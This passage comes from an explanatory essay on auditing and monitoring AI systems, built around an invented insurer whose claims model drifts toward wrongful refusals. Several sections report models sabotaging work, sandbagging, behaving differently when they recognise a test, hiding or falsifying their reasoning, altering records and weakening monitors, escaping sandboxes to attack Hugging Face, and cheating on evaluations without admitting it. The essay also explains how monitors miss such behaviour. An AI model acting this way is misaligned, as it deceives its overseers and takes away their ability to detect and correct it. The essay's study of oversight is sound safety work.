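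Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On models trained on conversations and given the stricter training, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent easily found behaviours that appeared in nearly every answer, such as flattery, but often missed those that appeared only in particular settings, such as the insurer's refusals.

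Sheshadri and colleagues also found a gap between what a tool reveals and what the agent concludes. Agents often neglected good tools, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never used it. Other tools misled them. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time on these. Agents also sometimes misread the right evidence. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and summaries described this, but agents took it for flattery. An auditor at the insurer could likewise see that refusals had risen among patients with several conditions and wrongly attribute the rise to stricter paperwork rules.

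These success rates do not carry over directly to real drift, because the researchers planted the behaviours. Narrow training of this kind tends to leave a compact trace inside a model, so drift that builds up from many small influences may be harder to find. In other ways, real drift may be easier to find. Nobody has trained the insurer's system to deny what it does, and its auditors can compare it with the launch version, which none of the 13 configurations allowed. They also know what the system is supposed to do, while the AuditBench agent started with almost no information about what to look for.

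Pooling the findings of several audit attempts improves the chance of uncovering a hidden goal. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that uncovered a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, partly because it stuck to its early guesses. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Three of four human teams had earlier found the same goal.

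Human auditors can still catch problems that averages hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, and a human auditor then had two hours to judge all five models. The auditor identified every model correctly, while the agent's report and scores exposed only one saboteur. The summaries of individual transcripts had nearly always flagged the other two models' sabotage, but it was lost among thousands of other transcripts when the agent combined them, just as the insurer's satisfaction score hides ten wrongly refused patients. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the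 transcripts with the worst scores.

### Rare faults in random samples

Auditors who simply read random decisions need a great many of them. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of decisions, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* random cases is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance, this requires

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Finding a fault that affects one in 10,000 decisions therefore takes about 30,000 cases. The insurer's drift would be this rare early on, when it affects one patient a day. At five minutes a file, reading 30,000 claims would take 2,500 hours, well over a year of one reviewer's work. Once the drift affects ten patients a day, 3,000 cases are enough.

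By the same formula, auditors who read 2,000 random claims and find nothing wrong can be 95% confident only that the fault affects fewer than about one decision in 670. At 10,000 decisions a day, that still allows up to about 15 wrongful refusals daily.

Auditors may also find a fault without being able to tell that it reflects drift. Suppose the system has always wrongly refused 50 claims a day for unrelated reasons, and drift raises this to 60. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 18 wrongful refusals instead of 15, a difference that often arises by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual level of statistical significance, the auditors would need about 86,000 decisions from before the change and as many from after it.

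A good hypothesis greatly reduces the number of claims auditors need to read. If 500 of the daily claims are complicated, and wrongful refusals among them have risen from 5 to 15 a day, about 770 complicated claims from each period would be enough to detect the change. Random reading is therefore mainly useful for estimating how common a known fault is, and auditors looking for an unknown fault do better to choose scenarios deliberately and compare matched cases.

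### Three kinds of measurement

One weakness of deliberately chosen scenarios is that a model may act differently in them than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches that partly compensate for one another's weaknesses.

A fixed set of tests shows whether a known problem has got better or worse between versions. It cannot reveal a problem nobody has thought of, and models increasingly recognise such tests. Observing the model during training and in real use covers a wider range of situations, but a rare failure may take a long time to appear, monitors may miss it, and changes in users and tasks make it hard to compare one month with the next. In a third approach, OpenAI gives auditor agents a large amount of computing power to provoke misbehaviour, and the agents adapt each attempt to the model's last response. These agents have caught models using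 other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones.

The insurer could do all of this on a smaller scale. Its 2,000 baseline claims are a fixed test, its appeals and medical outcomes are observations, and it could hire auditors who use AI agents to write difficult files. When the auditors find a new fault, they can add it to the fixed test, as OpenAI does, so every later audit checks for it.

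### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a clean audit is weak evidence of how it will behave the rest of the time. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

Models are recognising tests more often. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* says that the testing organisation Apollo Research gave evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. This awareness is also hard to measure, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*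 reports that Anthropic thinks its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe.

A model that notices a test can behave worse in it than in real use. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar coding work by real users. All six respected warnings more often in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

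A model's behavior depended on what it thought the test was for. When it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected them 61.3% of the time. When it thought it was supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, it did so only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers matched test and real cases only roughly, and six models are a small sample. Still, the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so such a test can help in choosing between two models even if it gives the wrong rate of misbehavior for each. In the insurer's audit, a system that mistook a difficult file for a test of fraud detection might refuse a claim it would normally pay.

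Google DeepMind's experience supports this. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) put Gemini models into 17 simulated work settings that gave them a reason to sabotage their task. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, and in up to 8% when the auditing agent pressed them harder. Many of these cases happened because a model played a role too enthusiastically or pursued a goal too hard. Recognising the test usually made the models act more safely, but sometimes a model concluded that it was supposed to show how well it could deceive. Making the settings more realistic and removing the nudges to misbehave usually brought sabotage close to zero.

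So the 2–3% figure depends on both the models and the scenarios, and is weak evidence of how often Gemini would sabotage ordinary work. But it shouldn't be dismissed as an artefact. In a discussion of the findings, a member of the Google team argued that a model that misbehaves when it reads certain phrases is in effect misaligned, because people will never manage to avoid all such phrases.

More realistic tests partly solve this problem. Google's team also gave models tasks in the company's real code for alignment research, such as reviewing an upgrade to the system that watches for scheming. Only a misaligned model would have a motive to weaken that system. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has a new model continue them. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that this method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12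 of the 13 categories of behaviour whose rates changed a lot after release, compared with seven for deliberately difficult prompts.

A model can still recognize a replay. When the audited model uses tools, such as a database search, another model has to imitate the tools' responses, and the audited model may spot inconsistencies in them if it is capable enough. Test settings that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so auditors have to keep improving them.

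The insurer can create realistic tests more easily than a company testing a general-purpose agent can. If its system only reads a file and returns a decision, auditors can mix test files into the daily claims, in the same format and with equally messy paperwork. The more the system also searches records or negotiates with a hospital's AI, the more of those records and exchanges the auditors have to simulate.

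### Bringing in outsiders

A company's own auditors share its habits and its interest in a good result. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried testing each other's public models instead. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports how four OpenAI models compared with two of Anthropic's own in Anthropic's tests. An auditing agent running on Claude held long simulated conversations with each model, another copy of Claude scored the conversations, and researchers reviewed a selection.

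None of the models was severely misaligned, but all of them did something worrying in the simulations. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more readily helped with misuse. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users. OpenAI tested Anthropic's models in return and found that the Claude 4 models generally prioritised the right instructions when instructions conflicted. It warned readers not to treat results from deliberately difficult tests as real-world rates of misbehaviour.

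The exchange also showed the limits of outside access. Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and it knew its own models better, so it avoided precise comparisons. In one test, a simulated financial professional asked for unethical advice, and GPT-4.1 recommended risky investments for a retired widow, which would roughly triple the fees. The model was following instructions, so an audit that only checked whether it did what its principal wanted would have found nothing wrong. An auditor who follows only the insurer's instructions might likewise overlook a harm that the managers had asked for.

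More recent arrangements give outsiders better access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research. thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months with unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but cannot ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently, though they may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

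### Whether audits survive competition

Two audits a year cost about five cents per claim, so a rival would save little by skipping them. Delay is a bigger disadvantage if the insurer has to hold back a cheaper or faster model until the auditors finish. OpenAI acknowledges that its own safety requirements slow its releases.

If auditors publish a dated report that names the version they tested, outsiders can easily confirm that the audit took place. They will have more trouble judging how thorough it was, because a superficial audit can also end with "no problems found". A regulator could test thoroughness by planting faults. For example, it could secretly train one of several versions of a claims system to refuse certain patients, give all the versions to the auditors, and publish how often they find the faulty one.

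A firm can afford to keep auditing while its rivals stop, and may save money if the auditors catch a fault before it leads to lawsuits. But the drift in the insurer's AI system lowers the insurer's costs, so its managers have a reason not to want a report that exposes it. Once they have read the report, they also can no longer plead ignorance in court. If managers choose and pay the auditor, they can pick one with a reputation for finding little, which gives auditors who want next year's contract a reason to find little. It would be safer for a regulator or an industry fund to appoint the auditor and charge the insurer, with a fixed term that the insurer cannot cut short. Few firms would accept this unless a law required outside testing of all of them.

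Auditing agents can already run thousands of scenarios for every one a person could write, and stronger agents should use their tools better than the small model in AuditBench did. But as AI improves, the models being audited also get better at recognising tests, and according to Infobae, the UK AI Security Institute has warned that the ability to oversee AI is advancing too slowly. An auditing agent may also overlook a fault it shares with the claims system, which is a reason to run part of every audit with a model from another developer and to have a person read the worst transcripts.

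## Monitoring by other AI systems

Two audits a year leave most of the insurer's decisions unexamined. A monitor, usually another AI model, can review every decision within minutes, which no affordable number of people could do. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models.)

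### What a monitor reads

The most basic evidence is what the system does. At the insurer, this means the records it opens, the decision it reaches and the letter it sends. This evidence is hard to dispute, but it often doesn't show why the system acted. A refusal over a missing page looks the same whether the page matters or is just an excuse.

A monitor can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. The text might show that the system first decided to refuse an expensive claim and only then looked for a missing page.

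The third source is the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a file. Engineers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and raises a flag if the total passes a limit. Inc. Russia describes a product of this type from the company Goodfire and notes that internal signals are harder to fake than outward behaviour. But an insurer that rents its model usually can't see these numbers. Taylor (2026), summarising *Loss of Oversight*, adds that simple probes are entering commercial use, while more advanced methods are not yet ready for most safety-critical work.

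When several AI systems work together, a monitor can also read the messages between them, such as those between the insurer's system and a hospital's billing agent.

How much all this reveals depends on the system. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.)

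### From a score to a response

The insurer's monitor would receive the policy, the patient's file, the decision and written instructions on what to look for, such as refusals that the policy does not support. It would return a score from 0 to 100 with a short explanation. The insurer would choose a threshold and flag cases that score above it. A lower threshold would catch more wrongful refusals but also flag more correct ones.

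*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, combines the two kinds of error into one score by multiplying the share of bad cases that a monitor flags by the share of good cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. One that flags 90% of wrongful refusals and 1% of other claims scores 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89.

When a monitor flags an action, the system can block it automatically, ask a person about it or log it. Watcher, a tool from Apollo Research, checks a coding agent's actions before they run. According to Inc. Russia, a fast general filter passes suspicious actions to a more specialised check, which can block them or ask a person to confirm them.

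Many monitors review an AI system's actions only after they happen. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) summarises a study by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, but its reviews come about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week. By the time a risk score arrives, a colleague may already have merged the code.

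The insurer could avoid this problem by holding each refusal letter until the monitor has scored it. A half-hour delay would hardly matter to a patient, and payments could go out at once. A power grid may need a response within seconds, so its monitor has to be fast enough to block an action by itself.

Evidence is also of little use until somebody looks at it. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test. Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did (Galetti, 2026, *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*). Inc. Russia reports that the agents' notes contained signs of deception, including plans to manipulate evidence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the investigators, said there was too much data to work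 out what had happened without AI. The technology blogger Simon Willison thought that OpenAI had also monitored its network traffic too loosely, a failing that better AI monitors would not fix.

### False alarms

If an insurer handles 10,000 claims a day and wrongly refuses ten, a monitor that catches 90% of wrongful refusals will flag nine of them. If the monitor also mistakenly flags 1% of the other 9,990 claims, it will raise about 100 false alarms. Staff will then receive about 109 flags a day, and only about one in twelve will be correct.

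| Wrongful refusals caught | Other claims flagged | Correct flags a day | False alarms a day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 90% | 5% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

Wrongful refusals are so rare that the share of reviewers' flags that are correct depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. Catching every wrongful refusal would barely change that share, while cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it to almost half. The combined measure from *Monitoring Monitorability* doesn't show this because it doesn't depend on how rare the bad cases are.

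Even the first monitor in the table is a large improvement on reading claims at random. At five minutes a file, checking its 109 flags takes about nine hours, slightly more than one reviewer's working day. Nine of the flags are wrongful refusals, about as many as someone reading 100 random claims a day would find in three months. But because only about one flag in twelve is correct, a reviewer who has just dismissed a run of false alarms may dismiss a real case too.

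The insurer can reduce false alarms by having the monitor check fewer claims. If the system refuses 1,000 claims a day and the monitor checks only those, a 1% error rate produces about ten false alarms instead of 100. But the monitor will then miss claims that the system wrongly pays.

Another method is to use two monitors in sequence. Suppose the first is cheap to run, catches 95% of wrongful refusals and wrongly flags 5% of other claims. It would pass on about 509 of the 10,000 claims, and a second, more expensive monitor would read only those. If the second caught 95% of the remaining wrongful refusals and wrongly flagged 2% of the other claims, it would produce about nine correct flags and ten false alarms. This assumes that the second monitor does not make the same mistakes as the first. In practice, both would probably have trouble with complicated claims, which matter most here.

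### Noticing a slow shift

These sums also depend on wrongful refusals looking wrong. A single bad act, such as deleting a patient's file, often does look wrong, but drift can consist of decisions that each look acceptable. Suppose the policy requires complete paperwork and a claim file is missing one page. At launch, the system would have asked the hospital for the page, but now it refuses the claim. A monitor that judges one decision at a time could find a valid reason for every such refusal.

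The change shows up only in counts over time. Suppose the insurer receives 500 complicated claims a day and its system used to refuse about 100 of them. Chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about nine a day, so ten extra refusals in one day do not stand out. Over 30 days, the expected total is 3,000, with a typical chance variation of about 49. If drift adds ten refusals a day, the total rises to 3,300, and the extra 300 refusals are about six times the typical variation.

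The insurer need not wait for the end of the month. It can keep a running total, a method that factories have long used to notice machines going out of adjustment:

today's total = yesterday's total + today's refusals − 105

with the total reset to zero whenever it would fall below zero. The number 105 lies halfway between the normal 100 refusals and the 110 that the insurer wants to detect. In normal times, the total keeps returning to zero. Once the drift begins, it rises by about five a day. If the insurer investigates whenever the total passes 45, it will notice the drift after nine or ten days on average and have a false alarm about once in four years.

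In the earlier example, noticing the insurer's problem in ten days instead of 120 would spare about 1,100 patients. The real gain would be smaller, because claims also vary with flu seasons and new hospital contracts, and the insurer would have to allow for these or set a higher limit. Drift that builds up gradually also takes longer to detect.

The normal level must come from a fixed period, ideally the auditors' baseline period. If the insurer recalculated it each month from recent decisions, the drift would gradually become part of the normal level. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers see a similar danger in software companies, where code written by AI agents accumulates until the agents and their reviewers use it as the standard for new code. The agents' blind spots can then end up in the tests meant to catch them.

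A rising total doesn't explain itself, so the alarm should start an audit, not an automatic return to the old model.

### Whether reading the reasoning helps

In July 2025, 41 researchers, including Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that when AI systems reason in human language, reading that reasoning offers an unusual chance to spot an intention to misbehave. They also warned that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how companies build models could weaken it.

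*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Giving a weak monitor more computing power also helped, especially when the monitor could read the reasoning.

A British test from autumn 2026 had the opposite result. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning.

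One possible explanation is that the reasoning made bad actions look justified. This would fit the theme of *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026). People seem to have the same weakness. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers worry that engineers who read an agent's account of its own code tend to accept its stated intent. At the insurer, a fluent paragraph about incomplete paperwork could lead a monitor to accept a refusal it would have flagged without the explanation.

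But this explanation is a guess. According to Exame, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference. The result comes from one simulation with one pair of related models, so it is weak grounds for ignoring reasoning text in general, but a good reason to test whether the text helps a particular monitor before relying on it.

The insurer could also run its monitor twice on each refusal, once with the reasoning and once without, and send the case to a person if either run flags it. In the British test, this rule would have missed at most 19% of the violations, because the run without reasoning caught the rest. However, it would produce more false alarms.

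Reasoning text can also leave out what actually influenced a decision. In 2025, Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame. This test may overstate the problem, because Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations counted as faithful by other measures.

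AISI tested five leading models on hacking exercises, running each model 475 times. The models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of their runs, depending on the model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Those rates are minimums, because AISI's AI monitor may have missed some cases. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) adds that the models often did not discuss the cheating in their reasoning. When AISI asked them afterwards, they both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

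### Models that write less down

Reasoning text is most informative when a model cannot do a task without it. If a model has to write out its steps to plan something harmful, a monitor can read the plan. As models learn to do harder tasks without writing out their steps, monitors lose this advantage.

*Loss of Oversight*, written by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for AISI in May 2026, warns that present oversight rests on properties of AI systems that will probably erode unless developers act, and that newer methods are not ready to replace it. The report draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities. It identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. For instance, models might reason in internal states instead of text, or store memories in a form that people can't read.

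AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagreed on important points, including whether AI systems will come to do most of their reasoning in internal states, and whether watching and blocking their actions would be enough to prevent harm. The second question looks easier for the insurer than for a company whose agents write software. A claims decision has a standard form, and doctors can check it against the file. An agent that rewrites thousands of lines of code can do harm in places nobody thinks to look.

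AISI returned to the subject seven months later in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes or less.

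*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar result with a broader set of tasks. It estimates that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Times measured on mathematics do not convert directly to claims work. But if a complicated claim takes a trained person 20 minutes, the insurer can no longer assume that a model must write down its reasoning to reach a decision.

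AISI also found that recent models are better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without being told to. In another test, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to escape weakly protected simulated environments without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

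The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding, from its own tests, that GPT-6 Astra writes shorter reasoning, which often omits or weakens the evidence that a monitor needs. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind also considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors.

The cause is disputed. Galetti suggests OpenAI adopted a design that passes intermediate results through the model several times before it writes anything. Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat* reports that OpenAI rejects a similar press account and denies aiming for less visible reasoning. The company attributes the change to Astra's greater ability to do tasks without writing. If the company is right, monitorability could keep falling as models improve, without anyone choosing to reduce it.

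Developers could also accidentally make a model's reasoning text less useful for monitoring. In another Anthropic experiment, which Exame describes, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints suggested. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints. Similarly, if a developer penalised a model for taking shortcuts and the penalty also applied to its reasoning text, the model might stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them.

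The insurer could easily make the same mistake. If it retrained its claims system to produce reasoning that the monitor does not flag, the flags might stop while the refusals continued. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves room for an exception because training a model's reasoning step by step might improve safety enough to justify some loss of monitorability. The insurer has no such reason to train its system to avoid the monitor's flags.

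Monitoring still works in many cases. AISI considers it useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. According to OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6.2, quoted by thezvi, the new Astra evades reasoning monitors better than the last one in some tests. thezvi accepts that monitors reading both reasoning and actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape, but expects them to stop working where they matter most.

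### Why competition favours monitors

Monitoring is probably the easiest of the five safeguards to justify to a cost-conscious manager. If the monitor costs two cents a claim, the insurer spends $200 a day on it, plus the wages of slightly more than one reviewer, whereas reading every claim would take more than a hundred reviewers. Inc. Russia reports that the startup investor Y Combinator has backed 106 firms connected with monitoring AI agents.

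Monitoring costs more for agents that work for hours and use many tools. OpenAI monitors all outside customers' use of Astra that involves tools, and acknowledges in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that this takes "significant compute cost". However, a developer can spread that cost over millions of users.

A firm that rents a model can keep its own monitor, but it cannot by itself ensure that the model stays monitorable. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes a way to make models easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power in total. A developer that takes this approach while its rivals do not will have slower or more expensive products. The Frontier Model Forum warns that commercial pressure could end the ability to monitor models' reasoning.

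OpenAI has promised not to let monitorability fall below a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. Micah Carroll, who works on safety there, wants AI companies to agree on shared limits to prevent a race to the bottom. In Europe, developers already report their assessments of monitorability to the EU's AI Office under an official code of practice, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). These reports let the regulator see a decline in monitorability but don't oblige anyone to stop it.

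Because monitors are cheap, they also give organizations a convenient reason to remove people. Once the insurer has a monitor, its staff read about 109 of its 10,000 daily claims, and nobody reads the rest. If the monitor consistently misses some kind of error, the staff have no ordinary way to find out, and over the years they also lose the experience they would need to challenge its decisions.

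A firm can weaken a monitor without anyone outside noticing. Raising the threshold for flags immediately saves money on reviewers' wages, and the drop in flags looks like an improvement in the claims system. The firm may be acting in good faith. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers describe how companies trim monitoring rules that have never flagged a real problem, although a rule against a rare disaster may be worth keeping even if it flags nothing for years.

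### Checking the monitor

The insurer can test its monitor as auditors test the claims system, by mixing cases with known answers into the daily files. If doctors write 200 wrongful refusals for the test over several months, without any being sent to patients, and the monitor flags 180, its catch rate is 90%, give or take about four percentage points. A regulator or outside auditor could write the cases and publish the result, which would help reveal whether the monitor's threshold for flagging had been raised. The cases have to resemble the subtle wrongful refusals that drift produces, because a monitor that catches crude errors may miss subtle ones.

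Such a test needs to be repeated whenever the claims model changes, because a new model can behave differently from its first day while the monitor still applies rules written for the old one. Successful appeals offer another check. If patients keep winning appeals against refusals that the monitor passed, the monitor is missing errors in the claims model's decisions.

A monitor from the same model family as the claims system may share its blind spots. The British institute could not always avoid using a related model. According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily required it to use only OpenAI's models to process Astra's full reasoning, and the institute thought this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

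The claims system should have no power over its own monitor. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own work and to weaken the monitoring of internal tasks. Their reasoning was still transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. A separate team at the insurer should hold the logs, the threshold and the monitor's instructions, and the claims system should be unable to change them.

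Some checks need no AI. Willison prefers detailed network logs and conventional analysis to AI monitors, partly because a model may try to deceive another model that it suspects is watching it. Similarly, an employee at the insurer can keep a running total of refused claims in a spreadsheet, using the letters the company actually sends, so that the total does not depend on either model's account.

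## Human vetoes

A monitor's flag has no effect until someone with a veto acts on it. Laws and company policies usually call this authority "human oversight" or keeping a "human in the loop", but use both phrases for arrangements that work very differently.

### Four kinds of veto

The insurer could require a reviewer's approval for every decision before the letter goes out. It could require approval only where a mistake would be irreversible, such as refusing a drug that a cancer patient needs this month. It could let the system decide every claim and have a reviewer overturn bad decisions afterwards, usually when a patient appeals. Or it could give somebody the power to suspend the whole system.

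| Veto | Time | Information | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before every decision | Several minutes per claim, while the patient waits | The policy and the whole file, as well as the system's summary | Pay and targets that don't reward agreement |
| Approval at irreversible steps | Longer per case, but for few cases | A reliable way to recognise those steps | A rule that the system can't apply or change by itself |
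| Overturning afterwards | Days or weeks, during which the harm continues | Appeals, complaints and medical outcomes | A reviewer who had no part in the original decision |
| Suspending the system | Little time to order, but a lot of preparation | Totals over weeks or months | Protection from managers who lose money by the stop |

Advance approval can prevent a harm, while later review can only detect or repair it. As a legal commentary on Mondaq points out, calling both "human review" hides which risk an organisation has reduced.

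The power to overturn single decisions is also a weak defence against drift. Suppose a system refuses claims because pages are missing, and a doctor who handles appeals overturns six of these refusals in one week. Those six patients get their money, but the system goes on refusing similar claims. She can stop that only if she can report the pattern to somebody who can suspend the system or order an audit. Power grid operators do not have time to approve each action, so they depend on limits they set beforehand and on the power to suspend the system.

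### What Article 14 requires

The best-known legal requirement for a veto is in the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the provision, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The law doesn't generally require them to approve each decision. But when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

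Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The insurer's reviewers, for example, would still have only 30 seconds for each file after a course on automation bias.

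The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets new dates for these rules. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Private companies therefore have a reason to start using a system before the deadline and avoid redesigning it.

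The invented insurer may never have to comply. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a list of examples, treats AI that sets health insurance premiums as high-risk. But it excludes claims management, because checking whether a policy covers a claim is different from assessing risk or setting a price. AI that a public authority used to decide on social benefits would count as high-risk. The Commission published draft guidelines on these classifications in May 2026, and Lehtmets (2026) notes that they also discuss how to treat private insurers and those under public law.

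### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore's guidance for organisations focuses on choosing when a person needs to be involved. MDDI, the country's digital ministry, announced the guidance on 22 January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, the country's authority for media and information technology, wrote it. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale. It describes four levels of involvement: a person can approve every step, work alongside the agent and approve significant steps, approve only critical steps, or merely observe.

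IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and at limits set by users, such as a maximum purchase. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. Every claim the insurer decides ends in one or the other, so following the recommendation literally would again require human approval of all 10,000. The insurer would have to limit approval to fewer decisions, perhaps refusals of treatment that has not yet happened and that the patient's doctor has marked urgent. If there were 50 of these a day and each took 20 minutes to review, two reviewers could almost handle them.

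IMDA updated its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 20 May 2026 (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The new version gives the example of a coding agent at the Chinese technology company Tencent, which may read files freely but needs approval to change them. That approval expires at the end of the session. Engineers can give standing permission for a routine command, but a later command of the same form needs new approval if it looks suspicious.

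IMDA also advises organisations to deny an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. For the insurer, this would have to mean holding the refusal letter rather than refusing the claim. Even that is not always safe, since a patient waiting for an answer about an urgent operation may suffer as much from a delay as from a refusal.

### The staffing sum

At five minutes each, approving all 10,000 claims takes about 833 hours a day, or 104 reviewers working eight hours each, before allowing for holidays, breaks and complicated files. At $40 an hour, that is about $3.33 per claim, compared with the two cents assumed earlier for an AI monitor. The insurer can't choose how many claims arrive, so a manager who wants to lower the cost will reduce the time reviewers spend on each claim.

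| Time per claim | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 104 |
| 1 minute | 21 |
| 10 seconds | 3.5 |
| 1.2 seconds | 0.4 |

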